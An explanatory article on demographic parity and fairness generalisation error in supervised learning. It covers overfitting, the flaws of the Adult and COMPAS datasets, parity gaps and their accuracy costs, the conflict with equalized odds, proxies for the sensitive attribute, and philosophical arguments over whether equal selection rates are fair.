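# Demographic parity and fairness generalisation error in supervised learning

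## Classifiers, groups and overfitting

Demographic parity is a fairness standard for automated decisions. It requires a classifier to give favourable predictions at the same rate in every group, for instance to women and to men. A classifier can nearly meet this standard on its training data and then miss it on new people, and fairness generalisation error formally measures the difference. Both ideas belong to supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program fits a rule to past cases with known outcomes.

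### Models and training data

A lender has records of past loan applicants. Each record contains the applicant's *features*, X, which are what the lender knew at the time of the application (income, debts and years in the current job). It also contains a *label*, Y, which is 1 if the applicant repaid the loan and 0 if not. The *sensitive attribute*, T, is the characteristic that divides people into groups, such as sex or race. With two groups, T is 0 or 1.

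A *model* is a function f(w, x) that turns one person's features x into a number between 0 and 1. This number represents the strength of the favourable prediction, or simply no or yes if the model outputs only 0 and 1. Here w stands for the model's adjustable numbers, of which a scoring formula might have a dozen and a neural network often has millions. Training is the search for values of w that fit the past cases.

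Although f(w, x) does not take T as an input, its predictions can still reflect T because other features often carry the same information. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) used 44 datasets to test seven methods for making classifiers fairer. They found that how well the remaining features predicted the sensitive attribute helped to forecast each method's effect.

The usual theory also assumes that the people in the file were drawn independently from one distribution. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which formally defines fairness generalisation error, starts from such a training sample S of n people, each a triple (X, T, Y). "Independently" means that one applicant's presence in the file has no bearing on who else is in it. "One distribution" means that all applicants, including future ones, come from the same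 population, with the same mix of features, groups and outcomes.

Even then, the sample can be unrepresentative. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of someone learning to judge papayas on an island where 70% of them are tasty. By bad luck, the sample could contain no tasty papayas. The learner would then conclude that no papaya is tasty and be wrong about 70% of the island's papayas.

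### Risk and overfitting

To score a model one needs a *loss*, ℓ(w, z), which measures how badly the model with parameters w does on a single person z. For yes-or-no predictions the simplest choice is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The *empirical risk* is the average loss over the training sample:

Rₛ(w) = (1/n) · [ℓ(w, z₁) + ℓ(w, z₂) + … + ℓ(w, zₙ)]

The *population risk*, R(w), is the average loss over the whole distribution, which here is the error rate the lender should expect on new applicants. The *generalisation error* is the difference R(w) − Rₛ(w). *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls this difference the "generalisation gap", and some other texts use "generalisation error" for the population risk itself.

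A model is *overfitting* when this difference is large. Suppose the lender has 100 past applicants, no two people have the same features, and half of the population repays. A model stores all 100 cases in a table. If an applicant's features match a stored case, it returns the stored label, and otherwise it returns 0. It makes no mistakes on the training sample, so its empirical risk is 0. New applicants never match a stored case, so it predicts 0 for all of them and is wrong about everyone who would have repaid. Its population risk and generalisation error are both 0.5.

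A crude rule might approve anyone whose debts are below a third of their income, and be wrong on 22 of the 100 past applicants and on 25% of the population. Its generalisation error would be only 0.03. It would do much worse than the table on the past applicants, but it would be the better model by a wide margin. A rule that approves everybody would have a generalisation error of about zero and still be useless, since it would be wrong about half the past applicants and half of everyone else. A small generalisation error means only that the training score is a fair guide to later performance, which may still be poor.

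An ordinary-looking formula can behave exactly like a lookup table that memorises its training data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set their readers the exercise of showing that a polynomial with a cut-off can reproduce such a predictor. Neural networks come close to memorising in practice. According to *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), deep learning typically reaches 95–100% accuracy on the training data of modern image and text datasets, even where test accuracy is often only 50–80%.

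Overfitting comes from selection. If w is fixed before anyone looks at the data, each of the n terms in the empirical risk has expected value R(w), so the empirical risk equals the population risk on average. This no longer holds after training, because the algorithm picks w for its good score on the same data. For example, a model that is wrong about 10% of the population has a probability of 0.9^100, or roughly 1 in 38,000, of classifying 100 random cases correctly. If the algorithm can choose from a million such models, about 27 of them can be expected to classify all 100 cases correctly by luck.

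The empirical risk is an average over individual people. Each applicant adds one term to the sum, and that term doesn't depend on the other 99 applicants. Under the debt rule, 22 applicants add 1/100 each and 78 add nothing, so replacing one applicant changes the total by at most 1/100. The expected generalisation error also splits into n separate comparisons, each between the loss on one person in the training sample and the loss on a new person. Laakom and colleagues point out that many of the sharpest results on ordinary overfitting depend on this split, and that a measure of fairness between groups does not allow it. Measuring a difference between men and women requires at least one of each, so it can't be done one applicant at a time.

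### Two kinds of guarantee

Nobody can observe R(w), so theorists prove upper bounds on the generalisation error instead. Because the training sample is random, the trained model and its generalisation error are random too. A bound must therefore come with a statement of how likely it is to hold.

If 1,000 lenders each draw their own sample from the same population and train a model in the same way, a guarantee "with probability at least 95%" means that, on average, at least 950 of the models will have a generalisation error below the stated figure. The guarantee sets no limit on the error of the rest, and no lender can tell whether its own model is among them. The 95% is also not the chance that a particular applicant gets the right prediction.

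Suppose the lender chooses among a million candidate rules, at least one of which is never wrong. A theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David shows that 169 past applicants are then enough to guarantee, with probability at least 95%, that any rule with no errors on those applicants is wrong about no more than 10% of the population.

A guarantee *in expectation* limits the average generalisation error over all 1,000 lenders, but not the error of each lender. The average is 0.02 if every lender has an error of 0.02, and also if 950 lenders have zero and 50 have 0.40. Errors can also be negative, so a lucky lender whose model does better on new people than on its own file offsets an unlucky one in the average.

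*Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2022) describes bounding the expected difference as easier than bounding the difference with high probability. Either kind of bound can be converted into the other, with some loss. If the generalisation error stays below 0.02 with probability 95% and can never exceed 1, its average is at most 0.07. Converting a bound on the average into a high-probability bound is harder. If the error is never negative and averages 0.02, the chance that it reaches 0.40 is at most 5%, but the limit guaranteed with 99.9% certainty is 20, which is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

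*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses "high probability" only for bounds that grow with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. As certainty rises from 95% to 99.9%, 1/δ rises from 20 to 1,000, but its logarithm rises only from 3.0 to 6.9. When the training algorithm uses random numbers, a guarantee's stated probability can cover only the draw of the sample, or it can also cover the particular model the algorithm produced. *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density* (2020) treats these two kinds of guarantee separately.

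How tightly a model's error can be bounded also depends on whether the model is checked on the people it was trained on. Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025) explain in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* that a separate test set gives tight bounds but uses up cases that could have gone into training. Bounds from the training set avoid this loss but are generally loose. By the paper's formulas, with 100 test cases and 95% probability, the population risk of a model fixed beforehand is at most about 12 percentage points above its measured error. If the lender used the same 100 cases to pick the model from a million equally weighted candidates, the margin rises to about 29 points.

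### COMPAS and Adult

Much of the experimental evidence on fairness comes from two datasets, Adult and COMPAS, and Laakom and colleagues use both. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted 118 uses of Adult and 81 of COMPAS, more than for any other dataset.

The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial risk score for criminal defendants. ProPublica journalists compiled it in 2016 to examine that score for racial bias. The version most researchers use covers 7,214 people scored by the authorities in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014, and the task is to predict whether each person reoffended within two years.

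The label in the COMPAS file records new arrests because reoffending itself is not observed. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that policing differs between places and racial groups, so the label's errors also differ by group, which is a serious flaw in a fairness benchmark. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had mistakenly dropped people scored after 1 April 2014 who had not reoffended, while keeping those who had. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the data and raised the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%, compared with 36.2% after correction. Because a person's outcome affected whether they were included, the file is not the random sample of the county's defendants that the theory assumes.

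The file's flaws matter far less for measuring overfitting than for making claims about real defendants. A researcher who splits the file at random, trains on one half and tests on the other is comparing two samples from the same flawed source, so the difference between the model's results on the two halves still measures overfitting to that source. But Fabris and colleagues point out that if the training and test sets share the same race-dependent errors, a model can pass a fairness test on both and be fair only with respect to what the file records.

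The Adult dataset contains 48,842 records from the 1994 Current Population Survey of the US Census Bureau, each with 14 attributes such as age, education, sex and race. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

The survey behind the Adult dataset was careful, but the dataset's weak spot is its $50,000 income threshold. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found in *Retiring Adult* that in 1994 this income was at the 76th percentile for the whole country, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. The large majority of Black and female records therefore have the same label, which makes them easy to predict. A standard logistic regression is right about 85% of all records, 91.4% of Black records and 92.7% of female records, whereas in most applications models are less accurate for disadvantaged groups. Ding and colleagues then rebuilt the data from census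 sources with actual incomes and varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy much more with the threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000. A method for enforcing parity can therefore appear to lose little accuracy on Adult because of where the threshold was set in the 1990s.

The data are also more than thirty years old, about 7% of the records have missing values, and it is hard to think of a decision that would depend on this prediction. Ding and colleagues published replacement datasets from newer census surveys, including an income task with 1.66 million records.

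*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) still lists 48 studies that use Adult and 30 that use COMPAS, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that most experiments test a method on one dataset at a time. The comparison by Simson and colleagues suggests that this is risky, because a method that does best on Adult may well do worse than others on another dataset. They trained 5,440 models across their 44 datasets, and the ranking of the fairness methods shifted considerably from one dataset to the next, with none consistently ahead.

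## What demographic parity requires of a classifier

Suppose the lender's model gives every applicant a yes or a no. Write Ŷ for that decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute T, which means that learning an applicant's sex would not change the probability that the lender approves them. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, this comes down to one equation:

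P(Ŷ = 1 | T = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | T = 1)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each side is the share of one group that receives the favourable prediction, called the group's *selection rate*. If the lender approves 40% of men, it must also approve 40% of women.

In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove that demographic parity is equivalent to requiring that each group's share of the people selected match its share of the population. If a quarter of the applicants are under 30, a quarter of the approvals must go to people under 30.

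The probabilities in the equation refer to the whole population, including future applicants. In *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, Dentcheva and Tian (2026) estimate them using frequencies in the available dataset.

### Gaps, ratios and more than two groups

Exact equality is rare, so researchers usually measure how far a classifier departs from it. The *true parity gap* is the absolute difference between the two groups' mean predictions over the whole population. When every prediction is 0 or 1, a group's mean prediction is its selection rate, so rates of 60% and 50% give a gap of 0.10.

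One can also compare the two rates by dividing the lower by the higher. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives both versions and mentions that some people connect a ratio of at least 0.8 with the four-fifths rule in US discrimination law. The two measures can disagree badly when approvals are rare. Rates of 60% and 50% have a gap of 0.10 and a ratio of 0.83. Rates of 4% and 2% look much better by the gap, which is only 0.02, but much worse by the ratio, which is 0.5.

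A less familiar option is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, so limiting the mutual information between Ŷ and T gives another relaxed form of parity. With two groups of equal size and selection rates of 60% and 30%, knowing the decision reduces uncertainty about a person's group by about 0.07 bits, out of a total of 1 bit. This number is harder to interpret than a gap, but the same definition works for scores and for any number of groups.

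With three or more groups, every group's selection rate must equal the overall rate. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) counts this as one constraint fewer than the number of groups, because once all groups but one match the overall rate, the last one must match it too. When there are more than two possible predictions, the definition in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) requires the rate of each prediction to be the same in every group. A lender that approves 40% of men and 40% of women would fail this test if it refused all the other men but referred all the other women to a loan officer.

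Researchers combine these comparisons into a single figure in different ways. For three equally large groups with selection rates of 50%, 40% and 30%, the largest difference between two groups is 0.20. *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (2023) instead compares each group with everybody outside it, which gives a largest difference of 0.15. Dentcheva and Tian report that when there are several classes, some researchers average the largest difference between groups across the classes, while others use average differences. A published gap for a problem like this is hard to interpret without its formula. It also covers only the groups that the analyst chose to compare. For example, if equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply for a loan, and the lender approves all the white men and Black women but nobody else, approval rates are equal by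 sex and by race.

Some versions require equal rates only among people who share a stated attribute, such as level of education. This lets the lender treat graduates and non-graduates differently. *Classification* warns that the result depends on which attribute is held fixed. An employer who knows that one group has less education could discriminate by demanding more than the job needs, and would still pass a test that compares only people with the same education.

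### Equal average scores and equal decisions

Most models produce a score between 0 and 1, and the lender uses a cut-off to turn it into a decision. Two groups can have the same average score but very different approval rates. Suppose half the men score 0.9 and half score 0.1, while every woman scores 0.5, so both groups average 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.6, the lender approves 50% of the men and none of the women. With a cut-off of 0.4, it approves 50% of the men and all of the women. With a cut-off of 0.95, it approves nobody, and demographic parity holds because both approval rates are zero.

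Requiring only equal average scores is a compromise that makes training easier. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) explain in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* that constraints on the decisions themselves are difficult to impose during training. A small change in a model's parameters shifts the scores a little but usually leaves every decision unchanged, so the selection rates can't be used to work out which way to adjust the parameters. Average scores can be used for this because they change smoothly with the parameters.

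*Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) uses "weak demographic parity" to mean equal average scores. "Strong demographic parity" requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in both groups, which guarantees equal selection rates at any cut-off that the lender applies to everyone.

Jiang and colleagues also show how to measure the distance from strong parity by averaging the absolute gap in selection rates over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. This average equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average amount by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution. In the example, the gap is 0.5 for every cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9 and zero elsewhere, so the average is 0.4. This is also how far each man's score would have to move to reach 0.5. The difference in average scores is zero because women are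 selected at a higher rate at the lower cut-offs and men at the higher ones, so the signed gaps cancel.

The distinction affects how to read the research on fairness overfitting. Laakom and colleagues define demographic parity as independence, but their formula compares only the groups' average outputs f(w, x). This is a comparison of selection rates if the model outputs only 0 and 1, or if the lender approves each applicant with a probability equal to their score, as in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024), where f is the probability of a favourable decision. In the second case, the men and women in the example would each have an approval rate of 50%. But if the lender uses a cut-off, equal average scores do not limit the gap in approval rates.

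### A definition without the true label

The equation for demographic parity contains Ŷ and T but not the true label Y, so one can check parity without knowing the actual outcomes. This helps in lending, where nobody finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

Bargh and colleagues describe how Dutch institutions use the representation version of parity. Investigators used it to examine checks on whether students who had received a government grant were eligible for it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires the same comparison when it assesses indirect discrimination in profiling systems that select people for closer investigation.

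The drawback of demographic parity is that a classifier can satisfy it without predicting well. A lender that approves 30% of applicants by lottery satisfies it, as does one that approves everybody or nobody.

A classifier can also satisfy demographic parity while being accurate for one group and inaccurate for another. Suppose that 30 out of 100 men and 30 out of 100 women would repay a loan. A lender could approve exactly the 30 men who would repay and 30 of the women who would not. The selection rates are equal, but the lender is right about every man and wrong about 60 of the women. *Classification* gives a hiring example, in which a company hires at the same rate from two groups but selects carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen employees then perform worse, which gives their group a bad track record. This can happen without malice, because the company may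 have more data about the group it has usually hired from.

### The cost in accuracy

A group's *base rate* is the share of its members whose true label is favourable. Suppose the favourable label is repaying a loan, and the base rates are 60% for men and 30% for women. A perfect predictor approves exactly the people who would repay, so its selection rates are also 60% and 30%. Its parity gap is 0.30, so it violates demographic parity even though it makes no errors.

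Any classifier that does satisfy parity must make mistakes here, and one can work out how many. Call the common selection rate q. If 60 out of 100 men would repay and the lender approves only 45, at least 15 creditworthy men go without a loan. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its selection rate and its base rate, so

error among men + error among women ≥ |0.60 − q| + |q − 0.30| ≥ 0.30

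The last step holds because the distance from 0.60 to 0.30 through q is at least the direct distance. Changing q between 0.30 and 0.60 only changes how the minimum error is split between the groups. At q = 0.45, each group has an error rate of at least 15%. At q = 0.60, the lender could be right about every man, but at least 30% of the women would get loans they would not repay.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove the general result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference in their base rates, whatever the method, so at least one group's error rate is at least half that difference. Allowing a parity gap lowers the minimum sum by the size of the gap. With a gap of 0.10, the error rates in the example must sum to at least 0.20 instead of 0.30.

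This sum weights both groups equally, however small one of them is. If women make up 10% of the applicants, a lender with perfect information could approve 60% of each group, make no mistakes about men and be wrong about 30% of the women, for an overall error rate of 3%. Equalising the two groups' error rates would raise the overall rate to 15%. Minimising overall error under a parity constraint can therefore leave the smaller group with all of the errors.

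The theorem gives a minimum, and real classifiers often make more errors than that even without a parity constraint. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have the favourable label (an income above $50,000). They added a second network to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal representation, and penalised the first network when those predictions were accurate. The table shows the results for increasing weights on this penalty. The last column gives the theorem's minimum for the sum of the group errors, which is the base-rate difference of 0.197 minus the parity gap.

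| Weight on penalty | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Parity gap | Minimum for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Removing most of the gap lowered overall accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely reduced the gap further. These losses come from the training method and from how much the features reveal about income. The theorem does not explain them, because the network's errors already summed to 0.275 without any penalty, well above the 0.197 that exact parity would require. The small initial loss may also be specific to Adult, given what Ding and colleagues found about its income threshold.

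### The conflict with equalized odds

*Equalized odds* is a rival criterion that does use the true label. It requires predictions to be independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, T = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, T = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1 the equation compares *true positive rates*, the lender's approval rates among people who would repay. For y = 0 it compares *false positive rates*, the approval rates among people who would not repay. Researchers call equality of the true positive rates alone "equal opportunity" and equality of the false positive rates alone "predictive equality". A perfect predictor satisfies both, since its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in every group.

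If the base rates differ, a useful classifier cannot satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity. Bargh and colleagues give a short proof. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. The people a lender approves are either people who would repay or people who would not, so

selection rate = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR

Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

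difference in selection rates = (p₀ − p₁) · (TPR − FPR)

Demographic parity requires this product to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the lender approves people who would repay and people who would not at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about repayment.

The formula also gives the size of the conflict. With base rates of 60% and 30%, a classifier with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups has selection rates of 56% and 38%. The gap of 0.18 is the difference in base rates (0.30) times the difference between the true and false positive rates (0.60). The parity gap of such a classifier grows as it gets better at separating good risks from bad, reaching 0.30 for a perfect predictor.

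Bargh and colleagues illustrate the options with an invented bank that screens 8,000 mortgage applications. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, compared with 10% of the 2,000 young workers. Each cell of the table lists the figure for experienced workers first.

| Classifier | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
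| Equalized odds only | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% |
| Parity and equal opportunity | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% |
| Parity and predictive equality | 45% / 80% | 30% / 30% | 35% / 35% |

The bottom two rows show that parity can hold with either half of equalized odds, as *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) also points out, but the other half then fails. With parity and equal opportunity, the bank wrongly passes 26% of the young workers who will not repay on time, compared with 10% of the experienced ones.

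Something similar happens with real credit scores. *Classification* uses 2003 Federal Reserve statistics on the scores and later payment records of 174,047 people, and assumes that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. If a lender chooses the most profitable cut-offs that give every racial group the same acceptance rate, the false positive rate is more than three times as high for Black people as for Asian people.

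This limits what an audit can learn from selection rates alone. Groups with equal selection rates can have very different error rates, and the table's second row shows that selection rates can differ even when error rates are identical. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend examining base rates before relying on a parity test. They criticise the Dutch human rights institute's framework for recommending parity without explicitly mentioning error rates.

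The proof requires a binary label. Suppose loans can instead end in default, late repayment or full repayment, and a lender approves 0%, 50% and 100% of the people in these categories, respectively, for both men and women. If the categories make up 40%, 20% and 40% of men, and 20%, 60% and 20% of women, the lender approves half of each group. It then satisfies both criteria, and its decisions are still informative about repayment.

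Parity also conflicts with *sufficiency*, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same chance of a favourable label in every group. If 80% of approved men would repay, then 80% of approved women must too, and the repayment rates among refused men and women must also match. A group's base rate is the average of the repayment rates among its approved and refused members, weighted by the proportion of the group approved and refused. Sufficiency makes the repayment rates the same in both groups and parity makes the weights the same, so both can hold only if the base rates are equal. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) lists this result alongside the conflict with equalized odds, which, unlike this one, a useless classifier can avoid.

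### Leaving the sensitive attribute out

Withholding T from the model does not in general produce parity, because selection rates can differ between groups even when the model has no information about group membership. If a lender approves everyone who earns more than $40,000, and 60% of men but 30% of women earn that much, the parity gap is 0.30.

Other features can serve as *proxies*, meaning that they reveal T indirectly. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which correlated slightly with being female in the United States. One such feature is a weak predictor of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many. Suppose a model has 100 independent features, each following a bell curve whose average differs between men and women by a fifth of a standard deviation. With equal numbers of men and women, the best guess of a person's sex is right 54% of the time from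 one feature and 84% of the time from all 100. If T helped the original model predict the label, a model trained without it can recover much the same information from its proxies.

*Provably Fair Representations* (2017) turns this into a limit on the parity gap. Suppose we guess people's sex from the decisions of the lender that approves 60% of men and 30% of women, guessing "man" for everyone it approves and "woman" for everyone it refuses. The guess is wrong for 40% of the men and 30% of the women, or 35% on average. The parity gap is always 1 minus twice this average error, here 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. So no decision based on a set of features can have a gap larger than 1 minus twice the average error of the best possible guess of T from those features. If that error is 50%, every model that uses only those features satisfies parity. If it is lower, whether parity holds depends on the model.

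Withholding the sensitive attribute T can make a classifier that satisfies parity less useful. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, the most useful decision rule that satisfies parity generally needs T, both to estimate each person's chance of a favourable outcome and to set a different cut-off for each group. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) shows that when T is not available as an input, the optimal classifier relies instead on the probability that a person belongs to each group, given their other features.

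A classifier that must satisfy demographic parity without seeing the protected attribute can treat members of the same group inconsistently. Suppose a lender has to raise its approval rate for women but cannot see applicants' gender. It can only favour applicants whose features are typical of women, so it may refuse a woman with atypical features while approving another woman who is less likely to repay.

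## Arguments and surveys on whether equal selection rates are fair

A lender can check its records to see whether it approves men and women at the same rate, but whether it should is a moral question. Researchers have approached that question through philosophical argument and surveys of what the public considers fair.

Philosophers usually test a general rule, such as "every fair classifier satisfies demographic parity", against particular cases, many of them invented. A single case in which the rule clearly gives the wrong answer refutes it. But this kind of argument depends on the judgement about the case being right, and it gives readers who judge the case differently no reason to change their minds. A survey can show how many people share a judgement and whether they would tolerate a rule in practice, but not whether the judgement is correct.

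### One hiring decision and three explanations

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 80 sales jobs. The company gives everyone a test and hires the 80 highest scorers, who turn out to be 50 men and 30 women. The parity gap is 0.20. To satisfy demographic parity, the company would have to hire 40 men and 40 women.

Whether equal selection rates are fair may depend on why the men scored higher. Past injustice could explain the difference. In that case, the test is accurate, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women could do the job well, but the numbers differ only because employers in this trade refused for years to train women.

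The explanation could instead be biased measurement. In this version, 40 men and 40 women could do the job well, but the questions favour men, so every woman scores a few points lower than an equally able man. As a result, 10 able women miss the cut and 10 men get jobs they can't do well.

It is also possible that the test is accurate, that nobody kept women out, and that more men than women chose to take a sales course open to everybody.

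*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls a fairness criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on predictions, recorded outcomes and group membership. Demographic parity and equalized odds are both oblivious. The paper shows that no oblivious criterion can distinguish certain situations that produce the same statistics but differ in what seems fair. Anyone who thinks the cause of those statistics matters therefore needs information, or an assumption, from outside the data.

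### Choosing the wrong people at the right rate

Several well-known objections to parity come from *Fairness Through Awareness* by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011). One is the "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a decision-maker deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against that group later. For example, a hostile manager could hire the 40 best men and 40 women who can't do the job. The selection rates are equal, and when the women perform badly, the manager can use this as a reason to stop hiring women. Dwork and colleagues also mention a milder variant that apparently occurs in real firms, where auditors check that enough minority candidates get interviews and the firms take less care to invite the strongest of those candidates.

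An employer can also select weaker candidates from one group by mistake. Suppose the most talented students in one culture go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in another culture the reverse is true. An employer who doesn't know this might recruit finance students from both cultures at the same rate, and would get the strongest students from one culture and weaker students from the other.

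Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, reply that the interview example applies parity to the wrong decision. If the firm interviews minority candidates but then hires only white ones, comparing hiring rates will reveal the disparity. This answers the interview example, but not the one in which a manager actually hires 40 unsuitable women. *Machine learning fairness notions* warns that discrimination is particularly easy to hide under demographic parity.

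These examples show that parity is not enough for fairness, as Dwork and colleagues say, but they don't show that a fair employer may ignore parity. A rule could require the company to select at equal rates and to choose the best candidates within each group, and the hostile manager would break that rule.

Dwork and colleagues base their fairness criterion on a distance between each pair of people, from 0 for two people who are alike for the purpose of the decision to 1 for two who are completely different. The chance of a favourable decision may differ between two people by no more than the distance between them. The largest gap in selection rates that this permits between two groups equals the Wasserstein distance between the groups, calculated from these pairwise distances.

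In the hiring case, suppose the distance is 0 between equally able candidates and 1 between an able and an unable one. The criterion permits a gap in selection rates of up to 0.20 if there are 50 able men and 30 able women, but no gap if there are 40 of each and the distances reflect true ability rather than the biased test.

Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action" for a decision-maker who wants parity even though the groups differ. In hiring, the method matches each woman as closely as possible to men of similar ability and gives her their chances of being hired. Similar women still get similar chances, and the selection rates of men and women are equal. Some able men have a worse chance than some less able women, but the decision-maker can't pass over able women in favour of unsuitable ones.

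The paper also contains an argument for parity. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have poor credit, compared with 10% of the majority. A lender shows one advertisement to people with good credit and another to people with poor credit. If it wants to avoid minority customers, it can make the second advertisement insulting. This drives away most of the minority but few of the majority, even though the lender treats people with the same credit alike. A parity requirement would prevent this.

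### Perfect prediction and who decides what is correct

Hardt and colleagues instead object that parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. They think a perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory, because it only reflects what actually happens. If 50 men and 30 women can do the job, then under parity a company that knows exactly who they are must still turn away 10 able men and hire 10 women who can't do it.

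They also argue that equalized odds gives a company that predicts poorly for one group a reason to collect better information about that group, because the requirement becomes easier to satisfy as predictions improve. The company has less reason to do so under demographic parity, since it can meet that requirement by choosing the group's members at random.

This argument is most convincing when the difference has an innocent explanation. It is much weaker when the measurement is biased, because a perfect predictor then reproduces the bias in the label. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) points out that a classifier can reproduce historical labels exactly, satisfy equalized odds, and still perpetuate the discrimination in those labels. If the company's label marks the 80 highest scorers, a perfect predictor chooses 50 men and 30 women and rejects 10 women who could do the job. For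 this reason, *Machine learning fairness notions* considers parity suitable when flawed or biased measurement makes the label untrustworthy.

Even then, parity corrects the problem only if the test ranks people correctly within each group. In the example, every woman loses the same few points, so the 40 highest-scoring men and the 40 highest-scoring women are exactly the people who can do the job. All 80 hires can therefore do the job, compared with 70 when the company hires the 80 highest scorers overall.

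Now suppose the errors are scattered at random. The test still selects 40 able and 10 unable men, and 30 able women, but the company can't tell which 10 of the 70 rejected women are able. If it replaces 10 of the selected men, chosen at random, with 10 of the rejected women, it can expect only about 63 good hires. The selection rates are then equal, but most of the added women are unable, and the 10 able women whom the test wrongly rejected are nearly as badly off as before.

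Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examines the arguments of Dwork and Hardt and their colleagues and finds the case against parity "rather weak". Räz also argues in favour of parity and holds that it plays a distinctive role in fairness. There is room for such a defence, because the self-fulfilling prophecy objection shows only that parity needs a further condition. The perfect predictor objection shows that parity reduces accuracy, but this counts against the fairness of parity only if accurate decisions are always fair, which defenders of parity deny.

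### Real differences and measured differences

Friedler and colleagues try to explain why sensible people disagree about parity. They distinguish the qualities a decision-maker wants to know about (the construct space) from the measurements it has (the observed space). The company in the example wants to know about sales ability but has only test scores.

Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so every method for making fair decisions depends on an assumption about it. One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements closely reflect the real qualities. Another, called "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of real qualities, even if their measurements differ.

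Each assumption supports a different criterion. If measurements are accurate, a company can treat people of similar ability alike by treating people with similar scores alike, and enforcing parity would break this rule. If the groups are equal in ability, enforcing parity keeps the decisions from introducing a difference between them. Friedler and colleagues prove both claims, but the second proof is short. If the groups are close in ability and their outcomes are required to be close, then the process has not pushed them apart. It is harder to decide whether the groups are in fact close in ability.

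Two groups can differ in ability even when the test comparing them is biased. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for a job that 45 of the men and 35 of the women could do, and the test exaggerates the gap by passing 50 men and 30 women. Hiring 40 of each would pass over five able men and take five women who can't do the job. Friedler and colleagues accept that demographic parity discriminates against the stronger group in such a case.

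*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the distinction to the prediction of reoffending, where, as with COMPAS, uneven policing can distort the recorded rates. Researchers usually can't measure the true rates, so they can't check whether the groups are equal. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises the framework and likewise notes that it makes the construct space unknowable. A company can use the framework to work out what follows from its beliefs about men and women, but not to test those beliefs.

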